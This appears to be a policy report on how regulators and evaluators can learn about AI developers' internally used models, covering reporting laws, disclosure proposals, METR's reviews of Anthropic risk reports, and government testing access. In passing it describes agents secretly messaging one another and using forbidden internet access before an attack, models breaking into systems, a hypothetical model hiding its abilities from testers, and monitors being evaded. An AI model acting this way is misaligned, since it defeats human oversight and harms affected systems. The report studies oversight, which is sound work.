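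The ambiguity matters less than it might, because the duty to send summaries does not depend on this word. The duty covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use", however limited the use. It is harder to say whether training and testing count as internal use, and nearly all the known incidents of 2026 happened during one or the other. A company that read the phrase narrowly could send the state an accurate summary of the risks from its employees' use of a model and leave out the activity that had led to break-ins.

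Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a system does rather than what its developer calls it. Duties could begin when a system does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. The last condition alone would have covered OpenAI's cybersecurity test in July. But regulators would have to trust the company's description of the system, so Kwon and Casper also consider a mechanical trigger that is easier to check, such as the total computing power the company has used to run the model. That trigger would also cover a harmless system that thousands of employees use to summarise meetings, and would miss a dangerous one that ran for an afternoon.

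### Reports on models that keep changing

Kwon and Casper also object that the rules assume stable products, whereas a company can keep changing an internal system. By March, a system that the company assessed in January could do things that nobody had assessed. Each change may have been too small to count as substantial under criteria that the state laws let the company set.

Three months is also long compared with the time some models spend inside a company. Suppose a developer sends its quarterly summary the day before it gives staff a new model. If it announces the model six weeks later, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the next summary is due about seven weeks after the announcement. Officials would learn about the risks of internal use after the period when only the company could examine the model.

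Kwon and Casper describe the state summaries as quarterly, but California lets a company choose a longer interval if it is "reasonable". In March, New York made any longer interval subject to its office's agreement, and Illinois followed. Neither state requires a company to report anything between summaries when it starts using a much stronger model, although New York's office could add such a rule.

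The EU's Code comes closer to this by linking new assessments to events, including changes in the computing power behind a model or in the tools it can use. But a company must update its report to the Commission only if it has reasonable grounds to believe the changes have materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. A long series of small changes might never require an update.

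Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing in the report that the model is safe to use. To limit the work, a report could generally cover only the most capable or riskiest internal model. The proposal would considerably improve horizon scanning if officials received each report at once, because they would learn about a model when its internal use began. Companies would still decide what "substantially" meant. A regulator could make that judgement easier to check by naming a few standard tests and a score increase that always requires a report, but a company could then train its models to stay just below that threshold.

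### A dangerous ability that harms nobody

Suppose that on 11 January 2027, testers at a large American developer find that a model can break into a hospital's network without human help. The test takes place on isolated computers, the model follows its instructions, and nobody is harmed. The company has no plans to release the model.

| Regime | Must the company report the finding? | When? |
|---|---|---|
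| California | Only in its next summary, if its assessment of internal-use risk covers the finding | Around 31 March, or later if the company has chosen a longer schedule |
| New York | Same, if the model has a link to the state | Around 31 March, unless the office has accepted another date |
| Illinois | Same as California | Around 31 March, unless the agency has accepted another date |
| European Union | Not as an incident; in detail only if the company places the model on the market | No fixed date while the model stays internal |
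| US federal law | No | Never |

The finding is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived anyone. The first report the company clearly owes anyone is therefore the summary due around the end of March, eleven weeks after the test. Even that summary might not mention the finding, because an assessment of internal use could leave it out if the company concludes that the ability would be dangerous only in the hands of outside customers. If the finding crosses a threshold in the company's own framework, the company must take whatever steps the framework promises, but the states do not require those steps to include telling officials.

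The EU might at least know the model exists. If the AI Act covers the model at all, Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model passes the computing threshold. The provider would probably have sent that notice during training, before anyone had tested for this ability. Under the revoked executive order, by contrast, federal officials could have expected to receive the test results.

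Small changes to this scenario would greatly change what the company must report. If the model had hidden its ability from the testers to get around the company's controls, and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the company would have to report it to New York and Illinois by 14 January and to California by 26 January. But if the test had been designed to provoke that kind of deception, the company would again have no incident to report. This exception has a sensible purpose, since companies would run fewer such tests if they had to report every success. But it also means that officials hear nothing about some of the best early evidence of deception.

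If the model had instead broken into a real hospital and a patient had died, all three state deadlines would apply, and the company would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if more people were in imminent danger. If it had broken in and only copied files, the states' AI laws might not require a report, though their data breach laws could.

All three states also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company could legally publish nothing, but a blog post claiming that none of its models could attack a hospital would probably be illegal after 11 January.

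## How reliable and complete are companies' own reports?

A ban on false statements achieves little if companies can write reports too vague to be false. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both cover internal use, but neither specifies which facts about internal models a company must disclose, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Their paper, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, is one of several attempts to specify those facts.

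### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues sort what a company would report into four categories. The capabilities category would cover how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on a few tests of AI research ability, and in which fields, such as hacking, they are far ahead. Usage would cover the models' tasks, how long they work without a person steering them, and the share of changes to the company's training software that a human expert reviews. Safety mitigations would cover the company's monitoring and whether it has tested if a model can fool the monitors. Governance would cover prohibited uses, who has access, and how the company plans to respond if a model misbehaves.

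A broader definition of internal deployment than the usual one includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if the public can also use it. This definition makes sense for a report because a public model with access to the company's training software can do damage there that it could not do in a customer's chat window.

The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues starts from how harm could occur. It names three risk factors, all of which must be present, and two threat vectors, or routes to harm, one of which is insiders. A company would report key indicators for each of the six combinations of factor and vector, and argue from them that the model is safe to use. An official would then know why each figure matters, which they couldn't learn from a list of test scores alone.

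For AI research automation, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. In one, a company instructs a model to sabotage research and counts how often its own oversight catches the attempt. Another is the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it. A third is a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. The measures are most useful together, because a growing AI role in major decisions and rising defects in AI work are more worrying in combination than either trend alone.

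All three proposals would keep some of this information from the public.

| Information | Who could see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test scores and staff surveys | The public | They give rivals little useful information, and companies already publish some of them |
| Broad descriptions of tasks, safeguards and prohibited uses | The public | They leave out the details that rivals or attackers would want |
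| How an internal model relates to other models | Regulators and auditors first, the public after a short delay | It could reveal a new training run long before release |
| How the company divides its computing power | Regulators; the public could see a summary or an industry total | It reveals research strategy and could push rivals to speed up |
| How monitoring works and where it fails | Regulators and trusted evaluators | Attackers, or the model itself, could use the details to evade it |
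| AI's role in major decisions; attempts to subvert oversight | Governments, perhaps as industry totals | It could reveal strategy or specific weaknesses |
| Indicators of insider threats | Mainly regulators | A dishonest employee could probably exploit them |

The easiest information to publish is often the least informative. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in sensitivity partly because the answers are subjective. An outside scanner would learn much more about danger from attempts to subvert oversight, but a company has good reasons to keep them confidential.

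Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not answer every question, so they prioritise four: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards exist, and what share of changes to the training software gets expert review. The comparison with public models is probably the most valuable to outsiders, who otherwise have to estimate the gap from old data.

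### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its weaker models, automating research in any field. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions needed work. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

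A small survey can miss substantial disagreement, even when its result is unanimous. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do a colleague's job, and all 20 say no. If 14% of all its researchers believed the model could, there would still be about a 5% chance of drawing 20 who did not (0.86 to the power of 20).

Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative answer when it summarised the results. This matters in a small survey because the person who skipped the question could have been the only one with doubts, and the summary would then have overstated how much the respondents agreed.

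The argument itself had a more serious flaw, because it overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A model that cannot replace a research team may still let the team work much faster, so dangerous abilities could arrive months earlier.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that were not in the report. Its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. The absence of public reports was reasonable evidence only because Opus 4.6 was on the market. If the model had been deployed only internally, METR would have had less evidence to make up for the report's weak support for its conclusion.

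The report's claims also cover only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Claude Mythos Preview was the most important model by then. METR notes in an updated version of the review that the claims do not apply to Mythos Preview.

METR reviewed another report on Opus 4.6, about the risk of sabotage by the model, more favorably. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. The problems in the February report therefore don't show that Anthropic's reports are unreliable on every subject.

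### The August report

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic also wrote in the report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

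METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to the Utah news site KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

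This criticism is narrower than some coverage suggests. Rodriguez contrasts Anthropic's August claim with METR's later estimate that progress had roughly doubled, but that estimate is for October. According to The Indian Express, the stronger Models 3 and 4 finished training after the August report's cut-off date.

The two claims also use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. If progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, which is METR's best guess for October, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been 1.2 times its earlier pace. AI would then have multiplied its pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), which is less than double. The October figures therefore do not disprove the August statement. The stronger evidence against the report is METR's judgement of the data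 from the summer, most of which outsiders cannot see.

Outsiders had to wait about twelve weeks, until 5 November, for that judgement. In the meantime, Anthropic published a firmer figure in its system card for Opus 5.5, which put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. An official who read only the August report would have known that AI was accelerating the research, but would probably have underestimated the urgency.

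METR could find the understatement because it saw more than the report. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers with only that access can find gaps in the argument but cannot discover evidence that the company left out.

For other developers, the closest thing to these checks is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside the four companies but did not compare their published reports with their internal data. Anthropic's errors are known partly because it publishes long reports and lets METR test them. The lack of known errors at OpenAI, Google and Meta is poor evidence of whether they report more or less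 accurately than Anthropic.

### Withheld, misjudged or never asked

A report can mislead because the company withholds something, because it misjudges the evidence, or because the questions never touch on the hazard.

Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written report can later embarrass its author. This seems optimistic for internal models, since a written record deters a company only if the truth is likely to come out, and that is less likely when nobody outside can use the model. Companies' own thresholds can also give them a motive to understate risks, because admitting that a threshold is near can commit them to expensive safeguards. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development by the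 time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

On the other hand, Anthropic volunteered a good deal of unflattering information in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says he thinks moderately better of the company because it revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, provided it did not silently leave out the worst of them.

One of those facts shows how a company can be wrong without hiding anything. Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous content. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then changed its assessment of the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons. A penalty for dishonesty would not have made Anthropic report a fault it did not know about.

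Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has withheld evidence or misjudged it. Anthropic may have kept its strongest evidence of acceleration out of the public August report, or it may have interpreted that evidence more cautiously than METR did. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several reasonable interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

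Even an honest and competent company can leave a hazard out of its report if nobody asks about it. The February report is a mild example. Anthropic asked whether its models could automate research, and a correct answer of no would still have missed the acceleration. METR noticed the omission because acceleration is closely related to automation, but an omission on a different subject might have gone unnoticed.

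The messages that OpenAI's agents left each other before the attack on Hugging Face are a harder test of the proposed reports. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages in late May, along with forbidden internet access. If OpenAI had completed all the reports shortly afterwards, the internet access might have added one to Chan and colleagues' count of attempts to subvert oversight, provided OpenAI defined such attempts broadly enough. The messages would probably not have appeared in any of the reports. Charnock and colleagues ask which worrying behaviours a company monitors, but a company that had never thought of agents running their own message board could answer truthfully without mentioning it.

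Anthropic at least recognises that a company may overlook some of the ways in which harm could happen. The misalignment argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered enough of them. The report spends about two pages on this claim and about nine on whether Anthropic's models have strong covert abilities. Page counts are a crude measure of attention. The imbalance is understandable, because a company can test a model for a particular ability but has no comparable test for harms it has failed to imagine.

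An auditor can catch a withheld fact or a bad inference by checking the company's answers against its records. The most important limit for horizon scanning is that the auditor could confirm every answer on the form and still miss a new hazard.

### What would improve the reports

The easiest remedy is to ask companies an open-ended question, such as "What have your internal models done in the past three months that your staff did not expect?" A company could answer in the one-page format that GO-Science suggests for horizon scanning, which is long enough to describe OpenAI's message board.

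Open-ended answers are hard to compare, and a company could reply that nothing important had happened. The people who write the report may also never have heard about a surprise, or may not know how significant it is, as happened at OpenAI in July. If research, security and safety teams answered separately, a regulator could see when one team mentioned something the others had missed.

Reports could also be due when something unexpected happens. Charnock and colleagues want a report after any significant change in how a company uses its internal models, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They also discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues for a new report whenever a change undermines the company's published argument that its models are safe. A regulator could go further and ask companies to write down the range of results they expect before they test a model, then report any result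 outside it. A company could avoid reporting by making its ranges very wide, but this would show officials how uncertain it is. For example, if it predicts that a new model will be anywhere from no better at hacking to ten times better, officials learn that it doesn't know how capable the model will be. The main drawback is that frequent triggers could lead to rushed, careless reports.

Raw data would be most useful for catching misjudgements. Anyone with the individual survey answers from February could have seen that one answer was missing. Outsiders can also use data to try other assumptions. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate of the boost from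 Mythos Preview was fourfold, which Anthropic also considered somewhat too high.

In July, METR (2026) used the code figure to make its own estimate of how much researchers' productivity had risen. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and code output rose by a factor of M, then under a standard economic model their productivity rose by a factor of the square root of M, or about 2.8 for M = 8. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also write longer code for the same job. If it used twice as many lines, useful output would have risen only fourfold, and the first estimate would fall to 2. METR says that Anthropic's internal data could resolve at least part of this uncertainty.

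Trade secrets are the main argument against handing over such data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that redactions made METR's November findings harder to check. But he argues, in a statement published by ETV Bharat, that revealing exactly what is driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about. His argument is strong for training methods and much weaker for survey answers or the average length of AI-written code. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), says the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Companies could provide some of that evidence without revealing how they train a model.

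Records of what agents did are the most promising data for finding unnamed hazards, because an analyst can search them for patterns that are not on any list. They are also the hardest data to share, because they may contain private code, customers' information and attack methods that work, and because a large company has far more of them than officials could read. A regulator would need a secure place to search a sample and staff who could interpret it.

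Paperwork is a weaker objection to reporting than it first appears. Charnock and colleagues did not measure the burden on companies, but they expect most of it to come from setting up an inventory of internal models, after which companies could reuse their existing tests and safety arguments. The burden on readers may be greater. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, and a small government team that received several such documents every quarter could easily miss the one important paragraph, which is a good reason to put surprises on a separate page at the front.

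Penalties for false statements are most useful against companies withholding information, and have little effect on how companies interpret it. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that its models' break-ins were best explained by misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that such an opinion was a lie. Heavy penalties could also encourage a company to investigate less, since it cannot knowingly misreport what it never looked for. Penalties would work better alongside an open-ended question about unexpected model behavior. If a company answered that there had been none, an investigator could compare that answer with, for example, internal messages in which a team discussed agents that had built their own message board.

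## What can governments learn through access to AI companies?

An investigator needs access to a company's internal messages to compare them with the company's answers. Most government access in December 2026 is much more limited. American and British officials mainly test models, with the developer's consent and usually before a planned release. The European Union can demand more, but it is still disputed whether its powers extend to a model that stays inside the company.

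### Four depths of access

At a briefing, company staff describe a model and officials ask questions. A company can arrange a briefing within a day of a discovery, and officials at least learn that the model exists. But they hear only what the company knows and chooses to tell them.

Tests through an interface depend less on the company's own description of its model. Officials give the model tasks and record what it does, while the weights stay on the company's computers. If it proves very good at hacking, they know how much harm a thief or a dishonest employee could do with it. Which version they test matters a great deal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US testing body, says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which brings its tests closer to the conditions of internal use.

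Testers also need the full record of what an agent did. The researcher Sayash Kapoor, quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a huge mistake along the way. A tester who checks only the booking would miss it. Even a full record covers only the test, and the same model may have wider permissions inside the company. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk.

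Documents and internal data show how staff use a model. METR needed such data to discover that Anthropic's August report understated how fast its research was accelerating. Access logs could also reveal misuse by employees. The main difficulty is the volume of material. OpenAI's search of its own records, for example, covered about 50 petabytes.

An official who works on site can follow up on a remark the day she hears it. At OpenAI in late May, she might have heard that agents were leaving each other messages and asked what else they were doing. But she might also have missed the significance of the messages, as OpenAI did.

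| Access | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Thefts and incidents the company has found; its own estimate of how fast research is accelerating | Whatever the company has not noticed or prefers not to mention |
| Tests through an interface | Dangerous abilities; some unauthorised actions by the model | Theft; misuse by staff; behaviour that depends on the company's own tools; most signs of acceleration |
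| Documents and internal data | Acceleration; weak security; misuse and unauthorised actions that left records | Informal decisions; anything nobody recorded or nobody has time to find |
| Officials on site | Surprises that staff have not reported; who makes the important decisions, and so early signs of concentrated power | Deliberate concealment; hazards that staff have not noticed either |

### The American and British institutes

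CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI says they allow evaluation before a model's public release, which could be months after employees start using it.

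The public no longer sees CAISI's assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration told the centre in June to stop publishing them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes this as a pause while officials carried out a new executive order. The centre was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had still not resumed publication when the Associated Press reported on it after the change.

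Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary agreements, but it seems to find more vulnerabilities than CAISI, or at least to get more credit. Transformer notes that the documents accompanying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Companies decide what goes into those documents, so CAISI may have reported other flaws privately. Companies also publish the documents when they release a model, so the public would not learn about vulnerabilities this way if a model stayed internal.

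Events in the autumn showed how quickly voluntary access can end. In a letter published in September, the British institute said that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. A British official confirmed in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* that the Trump administration had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them.

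The administration dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

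### The 30-day window

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects government networks, uses a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".

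Because officials count the 30 days back from a planned release, the window can miss much of a model's internal use. If partners had received Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement, a 30-day window would have missed roughly the first 12 days of its six weeks of internal use. For GPT-4, it would have missed about five months out of six. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face had no planned release, so the 30-day window would never have started.

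An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). That would have covered all six weeks for Mythos Preview but only half of the six months for GPT-4.

The order lets a developer ask whether a model still under development qualifies. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when officials presented the details to companies in August, they encouraged the companies to share models as close to public release as possible. That timing is sensible for judging what customers will receive, but poor for finding hazards that arise earlier. The framework would also limit which employees could use a model during the review and require detailed logs of who used it. Those logs could help expose theft or misuse by staff, but only for a few weeks.

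Outsiders know about these details only from leaks. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had decided to show the framework only to participating companies, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. The secrecy could also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry worried that companies left out of the meetings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

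DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. An outside scanner therefore cannot tell whether officials have examined a particular company's models.

### Powers to compel

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to hand over documents and other information to check whether it complies with the Act. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses or sends misleading answers can face the same fines as for breaching the Act's other duties. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and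 the AI Office made its first binding requests that month.

These powers cover tests and documents, but neither article provides for stationing officials inside a company. Access does not depend on a release date under either article, so the AI Office could act from the first day of internal use if the Act covers the model.

The Commission also needs a reason to investigate. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, but it has little evidence about internal models on which to base a suspicion. If the office finds something, it must protect trade secrets, and the Act gives it no general duty to publish its findings.

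Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses without waiting for a model's release. Much of their work starts with a letter, which gets them roughly what a briefing would. For example, Anthropic's letter to Congress about its models' break-ins contained an explanation that the company later walked back. Hearings, at least, are usually public. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks.

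Hassan also requested covert tests, which would have been impossible with internal models because they have no outside users. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. In less than 12 hours of testing, they got around the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help with an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The office published its findings in November without the prompts.

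| Arrangement | When access begins | Compulsory? | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Before public release, at a time agreed with the company | No | Not since June 2026 |
| British institute's agreements | Before deployment | No | Some, including in companies' release documents |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No | No, and the test itself is classified |
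| EU AI Office | At any time, if the Act covers the model | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Congressional inquiries | At any time, often after an incident | Only with a subpoena | Hearings usually are |

A House bill introduced on 10 November, the American AI Security Act, would make American reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA their covered models, with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before a first release or before deploying a substantially modified model. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, wants reviews before models reach users, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Unless "deployment" includes use by the developer's own staff, the bill would make reviews compulsory but no earlier than they are now.

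### Nuclear inspectors and drug trials

Kwon and Casper point to two industries in which regulators see much more early on. American nuclear inspectors work at the plants and have real-time access to monitoring data. Drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans before testing a drug, and results as the tests go on.

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are the closest comparison for government officials on site at AI companies. They can notice a change and ask about it, even if no form mentions it. But engineers know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous in a reactor with a licensed design, while AI companies have no equivalent measurement to show that a model is about to escape its controls. A system that the inspector understood last week may also have new tools and permissions today, and it may be running in a data centre far from the people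 who use it.

Frequent changes make inspection harder, but it can still be useful. Nuclear operators can make many modifications without prior approval if the modifications meet set criteria, and inspectors check a sample of the operators' decisions. Suppose an AI company makes 200 changes to its internal systems in a week and an inspector examines 20 at random. If one change is dangerous, she has a 10% chance of examining it. If staff have become careless and 20 changes are dangerous, she has almost a 90% chance of examining at least one. Sampling would therefore be much better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single mistake.

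In the United States, a company must file its plan for a drug trial and normally wait 30 days before giving a new drug to the first volunteer. An equivalent rule for AI would require a filing before the first employee used a model for real work, so officials would no longer have to wait for a planned release to learn about it.

A trial plan describes a fixed substance, but an AI company may keep changing its system. If it did so every working day, the version in the filing would be about 21 changes out of date when the 30 days ended. A filing might work better if it described limits that change less often, such as which computers the system can reach and what would make the company switch it off. Side effects may also be harder to find than in a drug trial, where doctors can examine the volunteers, since those of OpenAI's agents turned up on a German wiki.

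### Objections to closer access

Governments have few people who could do this work. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's search of its own records would have used up that sum in less than 20 days. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, although CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. If CAISI sent those people to work alongside engineers at five companies, it might have nobody left to run tests.

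More money would help CAISI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, and one draft bill would authorise $100 million. But more funding would not oblige anyone to act on the centre's findings. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced the company to take it offline, yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision.

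Companies also worry about leaks, with some justification. A US government employee accidentally leaked access to 52 of xAI's internal models. Testing models through an interface reduces this risk because the weights can stay at the company, and officials can read sensitive files on the company's premises without taking copies. But officials could still remember how the company trains its models and take that knowledge to a job at a competitor.

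Political misuse is harder to prevent. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use the June order's process for choosing partners against companies it is in conflict with. Tom's Hardware points out that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision the company challenged in court. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI. Transformer attributes his removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic.

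Officials have since asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but muted findings would matter more for horizon scanning, because even a well-funded centre gives no warning if it cannot report unwelcome results.

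The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors, since they do not depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would probably be better at correcting technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

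Companies have their own argument against a larger government role. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed in June to a White House request to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. But the company said this process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Although that is a reasonable objection to officials choosing a company's customers, it has little force against officials examining an internal model, because no customers are waiting for it.

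A better argument for voluntary access is that companies may share more when they trust the people asking. CAISI gets models without safeguards, whereas a company under a legal duty might supply only the minimum. But a request from Washington put Britain's access in doubt despite its trust, expertise and years of cooperation with companies. A legal right to inspect would be most useful when relations had broken down, and companies could still share more than the law required at other times.

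### Government knowledge and public warning

Suppose the NSA finds that an internal model can break into a common type of hospital software. A hospital manager in Ohio might not hear about it, and a health ministry in Kenya almost certainly wouldn't. The order allows nondisclosure requirements as a condition of access, and the test is classified. Officials have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a detailed warning could show criminals where to attack and make companies less willing to cooperate.

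Officials can sometimes protect people without warning them. The White House order also creates a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws and distribute patches. The hospital in Ohio could install a patch without learning that an AI model had prompted it. But a patch wouldn't help if officials learned that a company was using AI to double its pace of research. Legislators, other governments and the public would need to know about it to respond.

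Information can also be slow to reach the right officials within a government. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from a government mailbox to Australia's AI Safety Institute. Britain may be better placed, because its institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. In the United States, several groups of officials share the review process, and Gold found that companies were unsure in June which agency was in charge. When responsibility is divided this way, a warning may go unaddressed.

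Secret access also doesn't make official silence more reassuring, because officials say nothing whether or not they find a danger. It would help if they published a short notice when they found one, stating the type of system at risk and what its owners should do, without naming the company or describing the attack. Readers might still guess the company, since there are so few frontier developers. For the absence of a notice to be reassuring, officials would also have to publish how many internal models they had examined.

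## What can independent evaluators see, and what may they publish?

Independent evaluators published much more about internal models in 2026 than American officials did. The most important example is METR's November study of Anthropic, though readers couldn't verify much of it because Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

During their eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff got most of the data they requested, according to thezvi, who quotes METR's account of its access. The data included benchmark scores for internal models, the computing power used in training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and information on which employees were responsible for which advances. METR also saw internal documents about research that AI had done on its own, and a forecast of a future model's performance.

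METR interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. The interviews were wide-ranging, but their scope was fixed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant data that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring the acceleration. Their help was probably essential, but it meant that METR relied on the company it was assessing to explain the evidence.

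Long access affected METR's conclusions. One of its questions was whether a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, would soon stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further. METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it might have published a different answer if it had left after the first batch of data.

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

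In the Anthropic study, METR wanted to know whether progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. METR could find an unexpected answer to one of these questions, but it was not searching more generally, so it was unlikely to come across a hazard unrelated to them.

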